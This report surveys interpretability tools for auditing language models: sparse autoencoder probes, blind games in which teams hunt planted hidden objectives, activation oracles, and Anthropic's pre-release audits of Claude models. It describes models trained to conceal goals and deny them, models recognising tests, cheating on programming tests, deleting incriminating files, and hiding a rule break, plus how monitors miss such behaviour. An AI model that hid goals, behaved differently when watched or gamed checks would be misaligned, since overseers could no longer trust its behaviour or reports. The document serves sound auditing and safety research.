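A fairer test would use a task that suits the method, and the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind chose one where it expected sparse autoencoders to have an edge. The task was to detect harmful user requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025.

The task was difficult because the test data differed from the training data. The probes were trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Both sets included harmless requests that looked harmful. In training, such a request might ask how many words a dangerous-sounding text contained, while in the test set it might ask for synonyms of the text's key words.

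An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The team expected that a probe restricted to a few features would have to rely on the concepts that matter, and so would work better on unfamiliar examples.

Ordinary probes generalized better instead, scoring 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A probe that used a single feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, a probe handled familiar data almost perfectly but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar data. The team suspected that the autoencoders had seen too little real chat, but training them further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

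The team trained an ordinary probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals to see whether the autoencoders were losing information. The probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, from 0.999 to about 0.95. This means it ranked one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. The autoencoders therefore lose some of the information a monitor needs when a request takes an unexpected form.

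The experiment put the autoencoders at a disadvantage in two ways. First, ordinary probes were nearly perfect, so the features could at best tie with them. Second, the team had used features to find and remove accidental clues in the data, which helped the ordinary probes too. For example, a feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless examples suspiciously well, and the researchers realised that only the harmless set contained questions.

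Evidence from other tasks pointed the same way. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on 113 tasks. They included conditions in which features might have helped, such as very few examples, wrong labels or a change in the kind of text. Features did better on some individual datasets but gave no consistent gain. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say they were misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong simple method to compare against. The main exception, cited by Smith and colleagues, is work at Anthropic on detecting misuse of biology, in which features had a slight advantage.

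After these results, the DeepMind team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it kept them as one tool among several. The team was impressed by ordinary probes, which it thought developers could already use as monitors that take little compute. It could not tell whether the autoencoders' failure was fundamental. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or better autoencoders might find the concepts that these ones missed.

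### Why reconstruction scores misled the field

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later explained what had gone wrong and announced a wider change of strategy. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Yet it felt it had learned little in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper about whether they could make any activation understandable.

The reason was that the team had measured progress by how accurately a design rebuilt activations with the same number of active features. It found designs that did better, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful, so the team could not use better scores to answer the question that had started the work. In an earlier progress update, the Google DeepMind team's two main goals were to scale the method to larger models and to do more basic science on it. Neither goal required testing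 the method on an outside task.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) shows how misleading the scores can be. The team made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had invented, so they knew which features an autoencoder should find. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others, as in real models. The researchers then trained four leading types of autoencoder on this data.

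All four autoencoders captured 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common. The figure of at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet is therefore weak evidence of how many of the model's own features Anthropic had found.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. On standard tests, these versions scored close to normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well people or models can describe the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits.

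This does not mean that trained features are noise. In one of the restricted versions, each direction could still move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves room to learn a good deal. But the standard scores barely differed between normally trained autoencoders and restricted ones, so researchers could have improved those scores for years without learning whether the features were real.

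### Finding things nobody thought to look for

In all the failed tests, somebody had named the concept in advance, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this explains the results. Someone who already knows what to look for can write a prompt or collect examples for a probe. Unlike either of those methods, a sparse autoencoder produces a list of concepts that nobody has thought of.

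For example, a researcher might want to know what makes people click on news headlines. An autoencoder trained on headlines produces features for concepts such as protests, direct requests, economic inequality and cats, and the researcher can check which are associated with more clicks. Researchers have used the same approach to look for concepts in US congressional speeches that predict the speaker's party.

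DeepMind's experience partly supports this. Its researchers found the fault in their data without looking for question marks, and they doubted that ordinary probes alone would have led them to it. The team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for this kind of discovery, citing features that show whether a model knows facts about a person or place.

But simpler methods can lead to discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in datasets by training an ordinary probe and reading the texts it scored highest. A researcher could do the same with headlines by training a probe to predict clicks. The probe would blend every cause of clicks into one score, whereas an autoencoder would give separate candidates, so the autoencoder probably still has an advantage when there are many causes. Training autoencoders on a big model is expensive, so that advantage has to be large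 enough to justify the expense.

Researchers were still using sparse autoencoders in 2026. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them a valuable tool and described a new variant that averages over a turn of conversation. Orgad and colleagues include some ways of editing models with them among the field's concrete and validated results, so the record on known concepts is not entirely negative. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger and interpretability researcher agarriga calls the turn against them an overcorrection, but admits that they had not helped in agarriga's own research.

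Sparse autoencoders have also spread to medicine. *TRAIL-UKB* (November 2026) describes autoencoders for every layer of a model that processes people's disease histories. The researchers checked how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations, how few features they used, and how well the rebuilt activations preserved the model's computation. Scores like the first two had misled language-model researchers, so a medical finding from such features would need a separate test on patients' records.

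### How long the verdict took

The delay depends on where one starts counting.

| Starting point | Months to AxBench (January 2025) | Months to DeepMind's results (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, December 2022 | 25 | 27 |
| Anthropic's one-layer model, October 2023 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024 | 8 | 10 |

The most reasonable starting point is October 2023, when Anthropic first showed in detail that the features were meaningful. Clear results on steering and detecting known concepts came 15 to 17 months later, and they showed that simpler methods did better. Sparse autoencoders had reached stage two, a test on a practical task against a baseline, and had mostly failed it. The 2026 results make the case against using them for steering somewhat weaker but don't overturn it.

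Some of the wait was unavoidable because researchers first had to make the method work on larger models. A one-layer model that can barely continue a sentence has no useful representation of harmful intent. Anthropic had made the method work on a larger model by May 2024, and from then on the main obstacle was deciding what to measure. Outsiders were also held back because they could not examine Claude 3 Sonnet themselves.

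The release of Gemma Scope in August 2024 shortened the wait for practical tests. Training good autoencoders had been expensive, and now anyone could download a set, along with the models they were trained on. AxBench appeared five months after the release, and DeepMind's own tests, which started from the same autoencoders, appeared after seven. Test data had also become cheap. For AxBench, Wu and colleagues had a language model write their examples for less than a hundredth of a cent each.

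It is harder to test whether sparse autoencoders help people discover things nobody has thought of, because there is no list of correct answers to check against. The closest substitute is to hide something in a model and see whether people with access to the autoencoder's features find it sooner than people without them.

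## Blind tests in which teams search a model for a planted flaw

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in March 2025, describes a test of this kind that Anthropic ran. Amodei cited the test as practical evidence a month later. One group of researchers trained a harmful aim into a model. Four other teams, who knew neither the aim nor the training method, then carried out an alignment audit, an investigation of whether a model has harmful or unintended aims or habits. Because the first group had planted the aim, it could tell which teams had found it.

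### How Anthropic hid an objective in a model

The flaw involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit those mistakes. The researchers wanted a model that aimed to do whatever reward models score highly, even when the high score is a mistake.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers planted a flaw in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in two stages. First, they trained the model on texts that included invented documents about a nonexistent scientific paper, attributed to a group at the University of Oxford. The fictional paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes,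 and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of answers that tell people to see a doctor. Then they trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

The other five preferences served as a check, because nobody had trained the model to follow them. It acted on them anyway, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits. A team had to find that aim to win, so noticing the chocolate was not enough.

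Three of the four teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective, one of them in 90 minutes. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, as a customer would, and did not find it. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to elicit the objective, and searches of the training data.

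### What interpretability contributed

Looking inside the model may have made the difference, but the result can't separate that effect from the effect of having the data, because the three winning teams had both the weights and the data and the fourth had neither. With only four teams, the result could also be due to chance. If access had made no difference and exactly one team had failed, there would still have been a one in four chance that it was the team without access.

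The training data probably mattered most. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the interpretability tools in the company's earlier experiments worked by helping the auditor trace the model's odd behaviour back to that data. Researchers usually work out what a feature means by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, so a feature related to reward models could lead them straight to the invented documents.

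Later experiments with AI agents support this. The agents could find the objective using a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder was essentially a complicated search engine for incriminating texts.

An ordinary search engine can do that job too. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let agents search only the data from the first stage of training, the agents often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could search data from both stages did worse. They expected the fault to come from the second stage, so they mostly looked there.

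Ordinary questioning could reveal symptoms, such as the chocolate or a habit of asking for tips, but someone still had to connect them with reward models to identify their common cause.

The 2025 game therefore shows that sparse autoencoders were useful, because people who did not know the answer used them in finding it. Showing that they were necessary would have required a team with the training data but no white-box tools (tools that look inside the model) to fail. How much this matters depends on who is doing the audit. A company has its own training data, so it mainly needs white-box tools to save time. Someone who downloads a model usually gets the weights without the data, and so has far fewer alternatives to white-box tools.

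### When AI agents do the searching

People can take this test only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh every time. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, by Bricken, Wang and colleagues, reported results for an agent given the same test with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent succeeded 13% of the time when it worked alone under standard settings, and 42% of the time when the findings of many separate investigations were pooled. Neither figure isolates what the interpretability tools added.

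*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) measured that directly. The researchers used Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B and planted 14 behaviours, including flattering users, inventing citations and secretly favouring Russia's interests. They made four versions for each behaviour, 56 models in all. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

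An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%, and it was black-box, meaning it used only the model's inputs and outputs. With this tool, a second language model wrote many different openings, and the target continued them as plain text instead of replying as an assistant.

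The white-box tools helped with one group of models and made things worse for two others.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Almost no change, at about 34% |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
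| Conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

The groups are equal in size, so the average effect is close to zero. However, one of the five white-box tools sharply reduced the agent's success rate, to 22.3%. It steered the models towards honesty, which often made them admit to faults they did not have. The other four had an average gain of roughly 3 points, far below the 22.5 points from the best black-box tool.

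Sometimes a white-box tool provided the right clue and the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, where a better agent might have followed up the clue.

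In another case the tools made a large difference. With chat alone, the agent missed the flaw in one version of a model that was quietly hostile to AI regulation in 15 of 16 runs. It found the flaw in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with a newer tool called an activation oracle. But it found the flaw in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools, so here too the white-box tools were useful but not necessary.

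Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities).

### Tools that describe activations in words

An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. An investigator can give it activations from a suspect model and ask what the model is hiding. To do this, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put a placeholder in the question and added the suspect model's activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at that point:

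$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The fraction keeps the direction of *v* but sets its length to one, and multiplying by the length of *h* makes it as long as *h*. The oracle learned from about a million examples. In some it answered questions about a model's instructions, in others it classified a text, and in the rest it predicted the words before or after the activation.

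The researchers tested oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method, white-box or black-box, on three of four tasks of this general kind.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that an oracle can also get the right answer by reconstructing the text the suspect model was reading and answering from that. This wouldn't help an investigator who already has the text. The shortcut is less of a worry when the text doesn't contain the secret, as in the word game, but Barez and colleagues report that failures of this kind are severe and common in existing tools.

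A **natural language autoencoder** works without a question. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, *V*, turns an activation into a short description, and the other, *R*, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2 .$$

If the second copy can rebuild the activation accurately, the description must contain much of the activation's information. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

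As with sparse autoencoders, a good reconstruction does not guarantee a true explanation. For a couplet about a hungry rabbit, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Investigators can catch mistakes about the text by reading it, but they cannot check claims about the model's reasoning that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur in several descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods.

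They also returned to the model from the 2025 game. They trained the new tool only on general text, without the invented documents, and gave some agents no access to the model's training data. Agents with the tool found the hidden objective in 12–15% of their attempts. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The human game lacked this comparison, which is the best evidence so far that a white-box tool can reveal a hidden objective when the training data are unavailable.

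A 12% success rate is more useful than it looks because agents can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 72% of the time, compared with 26% at a 3% success rate. Somebody would still have to recognise a correct report among the ten.

The tool raised the success rate of agents that could search the data from both stages, but not of agents that could search only the first-stage data. It helped agents connect odd behaviours with their cause, but it didn't help them find many more such behaviours. When the researchers trained the tool on a later layer of the model, its descriptions no longer mentioned reward models. They had chosen the earlier layer because previous work had found the relevant feature there, and nobody auditing an unfamiliar model would have that hint.

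### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A tool that finds planted flaws is valuable mainly if it also finds flaws that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested three white-box tools on behaviour that nobody had intended. An AI agent picked out surprising answers that models had given to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find out what had caused those answers.

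For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the range of numbers a piece of code produced as 2 to 9, instead of 2 to 11, in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although they did not work as a maximum and a minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

The researchers turned thousands of such findings into a prediction test. Another agent read a conversation and estimated whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. Agents with any of these tools predicted no better than agents that only read the conversation. This held for agents based on models from three companies, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the agents used the tools. Barez and colleagues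 cite this work in concluding that current mechanistic tools give investigating agents no clear gains.

Karvonen and colleagues think planted flaws are easier to find because they look out of place. In the secret-word game, an investigator can list the concepts active when the model starts its reply and pick out any that never came up in the conversation. But the cause of Gemma's mistake was easy to see, and the difficulty was knowing that it mattered. The natural language autoencoder usually described both the cause and the behaviour, but it explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

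The test has two important limits. First, agents could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. Interpretability researchers often establish causes by making such changes. Second, every behaviour in the test had a cause that somebody could find by editing the prompt, so nobody would need a white-box tool for it in practice. A hidden aim, much like a planted one, might be active in many conversations that give no reason for it. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using these tools to explain everyday mistakes than against using them to look for hidden aims.

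Planted flaws also vary in how hard they are to find. In *AuditBench*, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time, averaged across tools, on models that had learned their behaviours from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from conversations and had the stronger training. Nobody knows which group is more like a model with an accidental flaw. Some accidental flaws may be easier to find than planted ones, since no one has trained the model to deny them.

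Interpretability has also shown promise on at least one flaw that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues object that Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. If so, the tool was useful, but asking a chatbot for ideas might have worked as well.

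Another difference is that players in these games usually know there is something to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, removed that clue by mixing three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work with two harmless ones. An automated agent tested the behaviour of all five. Sam Bowman read its reports and some of the conversations, and correctly classified all five models within two hours. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the others was lost among thousands of conversations. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so the test shows that people can catch an obvious saboteur without looking inside the model, but not what they would need to catch a careful one.

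### How quickly the tests followed the tools

These games belong to stage two, the test on a practical task. Newer tools have reached such tests much sooner than sparse autoencoders did.

| Tool | First detailed results | First blind search for a planted aim or habit | Test on natural behaviour by Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | October 2023 | March 2025, after 17 months | After 34 months |
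| Activation oracle | December 2025 | February 2026, after 2 months | After 8 months |
| Natural language autoencoder | May 2026 | May 2026, in the same paper | After 3 months |

Researchers could test the newer tools quickly because they already had models with planted flaws and agents that could investigate them hundreds of times. The main obstacle to using these tools routinely is now how well they perform rather than the wait for a test. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release, so the tool reached stage three before the most demanding stage-two test, on natural behaviour, had been done.

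## Interpretability in the safety checks before a model's release

Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, have included findings about the models' internals since September 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes what the company believed was the first examination of a leading language model's internals before its release. This work had reached stage three, a trial in real conditions, because it took place while Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model.

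A result counts as actionable only if it led somebody to change how the model was trained or tested, restrict the model, or hold it back. A result can appear in a system card without having any of these effects.

### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Safety testers often use honeypots, invented situations that give a model an opportunity and a reason to do something wrong. In one, the model works as a company's assistant and could delete evidence that it recommended suppliers who paid it. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 100 such prompts, and the model misbehaved on none, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

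A perfect score was therefore hard to interpret, because Sonnet 4.5 might behave well everywhere or only when it notices a test. The simplest correction is to score only the answers that don't mention testing, but that would have left fewer than 20 of the 100. It would also have kept any answer in which the model recognised the test without mentioning it.

Anthropic had some evidence that the model recognized tests without saying so. Its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a version of Sonnet 4.5 from post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They then compared an early version with the finished model to see which features had become more active. On the honeypots, a feature for fake or suspicious content increased the most. The researchers measured it on the prompts alone, so the increase could not simply reflect the model's own remarks about tests.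 The features hardly changed on ordinary documents.

To find out whether this recognition affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed it with steering vectors. They built some of the vectors from pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair said that the assistant was undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the other said that it was having a conversation with a user. The researchers recorded the model's activation at the end of each prompt, took the difference, and subtracted a multiple of it while the model worked on the honeypots:

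$$v = h(\text{testing}) - h(\text{conversation}), \qquad h' = h - c\,v .$$

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the testing prompt produced (3, 1) while the conversation prompt produced (1, 1). The vector *v* is then (2, 0). If a honeypot produces (2.5, 4), subtracting half of *v* gives (1.5, 4). Only the first number changes, because the two prompts differed only there.

The researchers tried four vectors of this kind and ten sparse autoencoder features for related ideas, such as fiction or living in a simulation. Suppressing any of the 14 made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often. With some of them, the model also began to misbehave. The rate was 8–9% in the worst case, but between 0% and 5% for most of the vectors. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen features equally strongly, and the model still never misbehaved, so general damage to the model probably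 doesn't explain the increase.

They repeated the experiment on two other sets of tests, with weaker results.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing | Misbehaviour, normal | Misbehaviour, recognition suppressed | Misbehaviour of the older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not stated |

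The researchers also suppressed recognition during longer automated audits, in which another AI model invents a situation and plays the other characters. Sonnet 4.5 then became more willing to go along with harmful instructions, but it did not start pursuing harmful aims of its own. Its scores were still no worse than those of Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

### What the correction could not establish

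The steered Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 8 of 100 cases, which is statistically compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The test therefore can't show that it was better than Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 11% of the time. The 8% figure is also the highest of 14 results, and the highest of several noisy measurements tends to overestimate the true rate.

Subtracting a vector can also make the model less alert to a possible test than it would ever be with a real customer. In the two-number example, subtracting all of *v* would bring the first number down to 0.5, below its value of 1 in an ordinary conversation. Anthropic chose the steering strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that did not make the model incoherent. In one case, the steered model deleted incriminating files without any of the deliberation that usually comes before such an act. Anthropic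 acknowledged that steering might simply have made the model's reasoning worse.

Another possibility is that the vectors represented more than the model's recognition that it was being tested. If a prompt about testing also makes a model more conscientious, subtracting the vector removes some of that conscientiousness too. Anthropic thought this unlikely because the prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour, but could not rule it out.

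The researchers also checked whether the features mattered without steering. They tried to use four of the features to predict which of 1,000 answers from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 were misaligned. Among answers that did not mention testing, the predictions were better than chance but weak. Test recognition probably explains only a small part of the model's good behaviour on these prompts.

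Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, had the same difficulty when it examined Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that the low rates of deception it measured were partly due to the model recognising that it was being tested.

Anthropic released the model. The internal results made the company more confident in that decision, since even the worst steered version looked no worse than models already on sale. They also affected how people read a score and gave Anthropic a reason to make its tests more realistic. The company recommended that such audits become a standard part of safety testing.

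Neel Nanda suggested this use of steering in May 2025, so the idea took about four months to reach a pre-release audit. This was quick because the method was already known and required little more than two prompts and a subtraction.

Developers can sometimes find reason to distrust a test by reading a model's answers, without looking inside the model. Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results for one group of extreme scenarios. Haiku's answers had often described the scenarios as tests, and the scenarios were so alike that Anthropic assumed the model recognised the others as tests too.

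### Explaining odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) repeats the steering experiment more carefully. The researchers set the strength of each vector to a tenth of the typical activation size, which was about as high as they could go before the model produced strange text. As controls, they used vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to the subject of the experiment, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

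Suppressing one of the four test-recognition vectors clearly made Opus 4.6 more willing to cooperate with people who wanted to misuse it. Its overall score became worse than Opus 4.5's, though still better than Sonnet 4.5's. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in scenarios about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The researchers also looked for sandbagging by suppressing the same vectors during a biology exam, but the model's marks did not change.

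This time they checked how much recognition the steering had removed. They took activations from 50 random points in each answer to the blackmail scenario, used a tool that describes activations in words, and looked for any mention of a test. Steering almost eliminated spoken recognition, but unspoken recognition remained fairly common. The steered scores may therefore still be too favourable. However, the check counted an answer if any one of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. If the tool did so by mistake only 2% of the time, independently at each point, it would still flag

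$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

of answers from a model that suspected nothing. The fall after steering is more informative than the level that remained.

The card also describes how researchers used interpretability to explain particular faults. In one test, a software tool gave the wrong answer to a calculation, 492 instead of 491, and Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features for deception were active, which suggested that the model might be lying on purpose. The researchers traced which features had influenced the answer. The model had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and this result had outweighed the tool's output. The deception features became active only after the model had written the wrong report. Anthropic concluded that the model had not set out to deceive, though the model seemed to register afterwards that its statement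 was misleading.

In this case, a monitor that checked only for deception features would have flagged a false statement but misidentified its cause. A developer who relied on it might have tried to train away an intention to deceive that the model did not have.

In another case, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24 but wrote 48, with growing signs of frustration. The training data wrongly gave 48 as the answer, so training had rewarded the model for writing it. The researchers traced the 48 to a feature that was already active while the model read the question, which supports the explanation that it had memorised the wrong answer. Anyone who compared the answer key with the model's working could have found the faulty label, but the internal evidence helped to show why the model kept writing 48.

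None of the problems Anthropic found in Opus 4.6 changed its decision to release the model. When Anthropic looked for the cause of the model's unexpected replies in Russian, it did find faulty training examples, which is closer to a change in how a model is made. Apollo, an outside tester, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6. The model mentioned testing so often that Apollo thought it would learn little without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take a long time. Anthropic's internal methods did not solve that problem for Apollo.

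### A 24-hour check before staff could use Mythos Preview

By early 2026 Anthropic was also worried about what a new model might do inside the company. Staff had normally been able to use an early version as soon as it passed tests during training, often as an agent with access to the company's computer systems. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, Anthropic kept the first usable version of this model away from such work for 24 hours while a small group tested it.

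People from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen kinds of test at the same time. One was an automated audit, which they also ran while suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested. They found no sign of consistent harmful aims and combined their findings into a single recommendation to go ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation before allowing wider use, and staff received the model on 24 February.

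The method first appeared in a system card in September 2025, and within five months it was part of a formal decision about access to a model. Access was approved, but it might have been withheld if the steered audit had gone badly. That makes this a stronger example of practical use than a chapter in a report.

But the check missed the worst behaviour. By monitoring its staff's later use of early versions of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model took reckless actions to finish its tasks and, in rare cases, broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic said the check had missed this because the 24-hour limit led to a focus on obvious faults, the automated auditor did not imitate very long tasks well, and rare behaviour takes many attempts to find. Steering the model so that it didn't recognise tests could not solve these problems, because a model can't misbehave in a situation that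 the test never creates. Anthropic still thought the check worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models.

The company also decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the general public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, which ordinary capability tests had revealed. Interpretability played no evident part in this decision, the most consequential one about release in the card.

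### Where the figure of 29% comes from

The same card reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. The researchers first removed scenarios that openly told the model about testing or monitoring. They then applied the tool that describes activations in words to the model's activations just before it replied, and another model judged whether each description mentioned a test.

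The percentage showing recognition of a test depends heavily on whether the unit is a reply, a conversation or an investigation. Of single replies, 83.0% showed no recognition, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed recognition, most of it unspoken. Of separate conversations, 71.3% had no unspoken recognition, and the remaining 28.7% matches the reported 29%. Of investigations, which can contain dozens of conversations, more than half had some unspoken recognition, partly because the auditor sometimes discussed the test openly towards the end.

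Longer units have higher rates because the tool has more chances to find something in them. If each reply independently had a 7% chance of showing unspoken recognition, a conversation with five replies would have about a 30% chance of containing at least one such reply.

Some of these detections may be mistakes, so the comparison with ordinary work is useful. The researchers applied the tool to 465 transcripts of staff using the model for programming, which contained about 2,700 replies. It flagged seven replies, in at most 1.5% of the transcripts, as showing that the model thought it was being tested. The large difference suggests that the tool is detecting something real about the test scenarios. However, programming sessions rarely involve the dramatic situations that testers invent, and Anthropic noted that a real emergency might also make the model suspect a test.

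As a second method, the researchers built a probe from pairs of prompts, one mentioning an evaluation and the other not. Its readings were noisy and only weakly related to the descriptions, so Anthropic had more confidence in cases that both methods flagged. In one of these, a simulated credit union customer hinted subtly at suicidal thoughts. Mythos Preview responded with care and offered a crisis line, while descriptions of its activations referred to the exchange as a safety test.

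Anthropic considered 29% low enough to conclude, together with its other evidence, that it understood the model's behaviour in unusual situations reasonably well. It did not say what rate would have been too high. Without a limit chosen in advance, such a figure is hard to use in a release decision, because almost any value can be called acceptable afterwards. Anthropic also had not applied the method to older models, so it could not tell whether the problem was growing.

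The steering results are easier to act on. Suppressing three related vectors in an early version of Mythos Preview made its behaviour moderately worse, mostly because it helped more with harmful requests. The steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Before the next release, a developer could set a limit on how much worse such steering may make a model's behaviour, though that limit would be subject to all the uncertainties of the Sonnet 4.5 experiment.

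### When internal findings changed the training

The clearest practical effect of interpretability in the Mythos Preview card concerns training. In samples of the model's training tasks, Anthropic monitored features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. It flagged a transcript when one of these features was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those with an innocent explanation, such as a story about a liar. Researchers read the most worrying groups.

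In one flagged transcript, the task required the model to delete some files. Because of a bug, the model had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. The output looked successful, but rewarding it might have taught the model to ignore restrictions, even ones it represents internally as moral limits.

Anthropic states that it sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring revealed. It never rewarded or penalised the model for the feature readings themselves, which fits Amodei's warning against training directly on a scan's results. The fixes are actionable results, since readings of a model's activations led Anthropic to change how it trained the model.

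It is less clear how much the monitoring added. Anthropic did not report the number of fixes. It also had Claude summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and look for anything surprising, without examining the model's internals, but did not report how many of the same problems this review found. Comparing the two would show whether monitoring the features caught problems that reading the transcripts missed.

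In a related investigation, researchers tried to find out why some unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on tasks, had become more common during post-training. They struggled to connect the increase with particular features, whose effects often changed during training. They had more success with a simpler method, searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the bad behaviour. In some cases, this led them to examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

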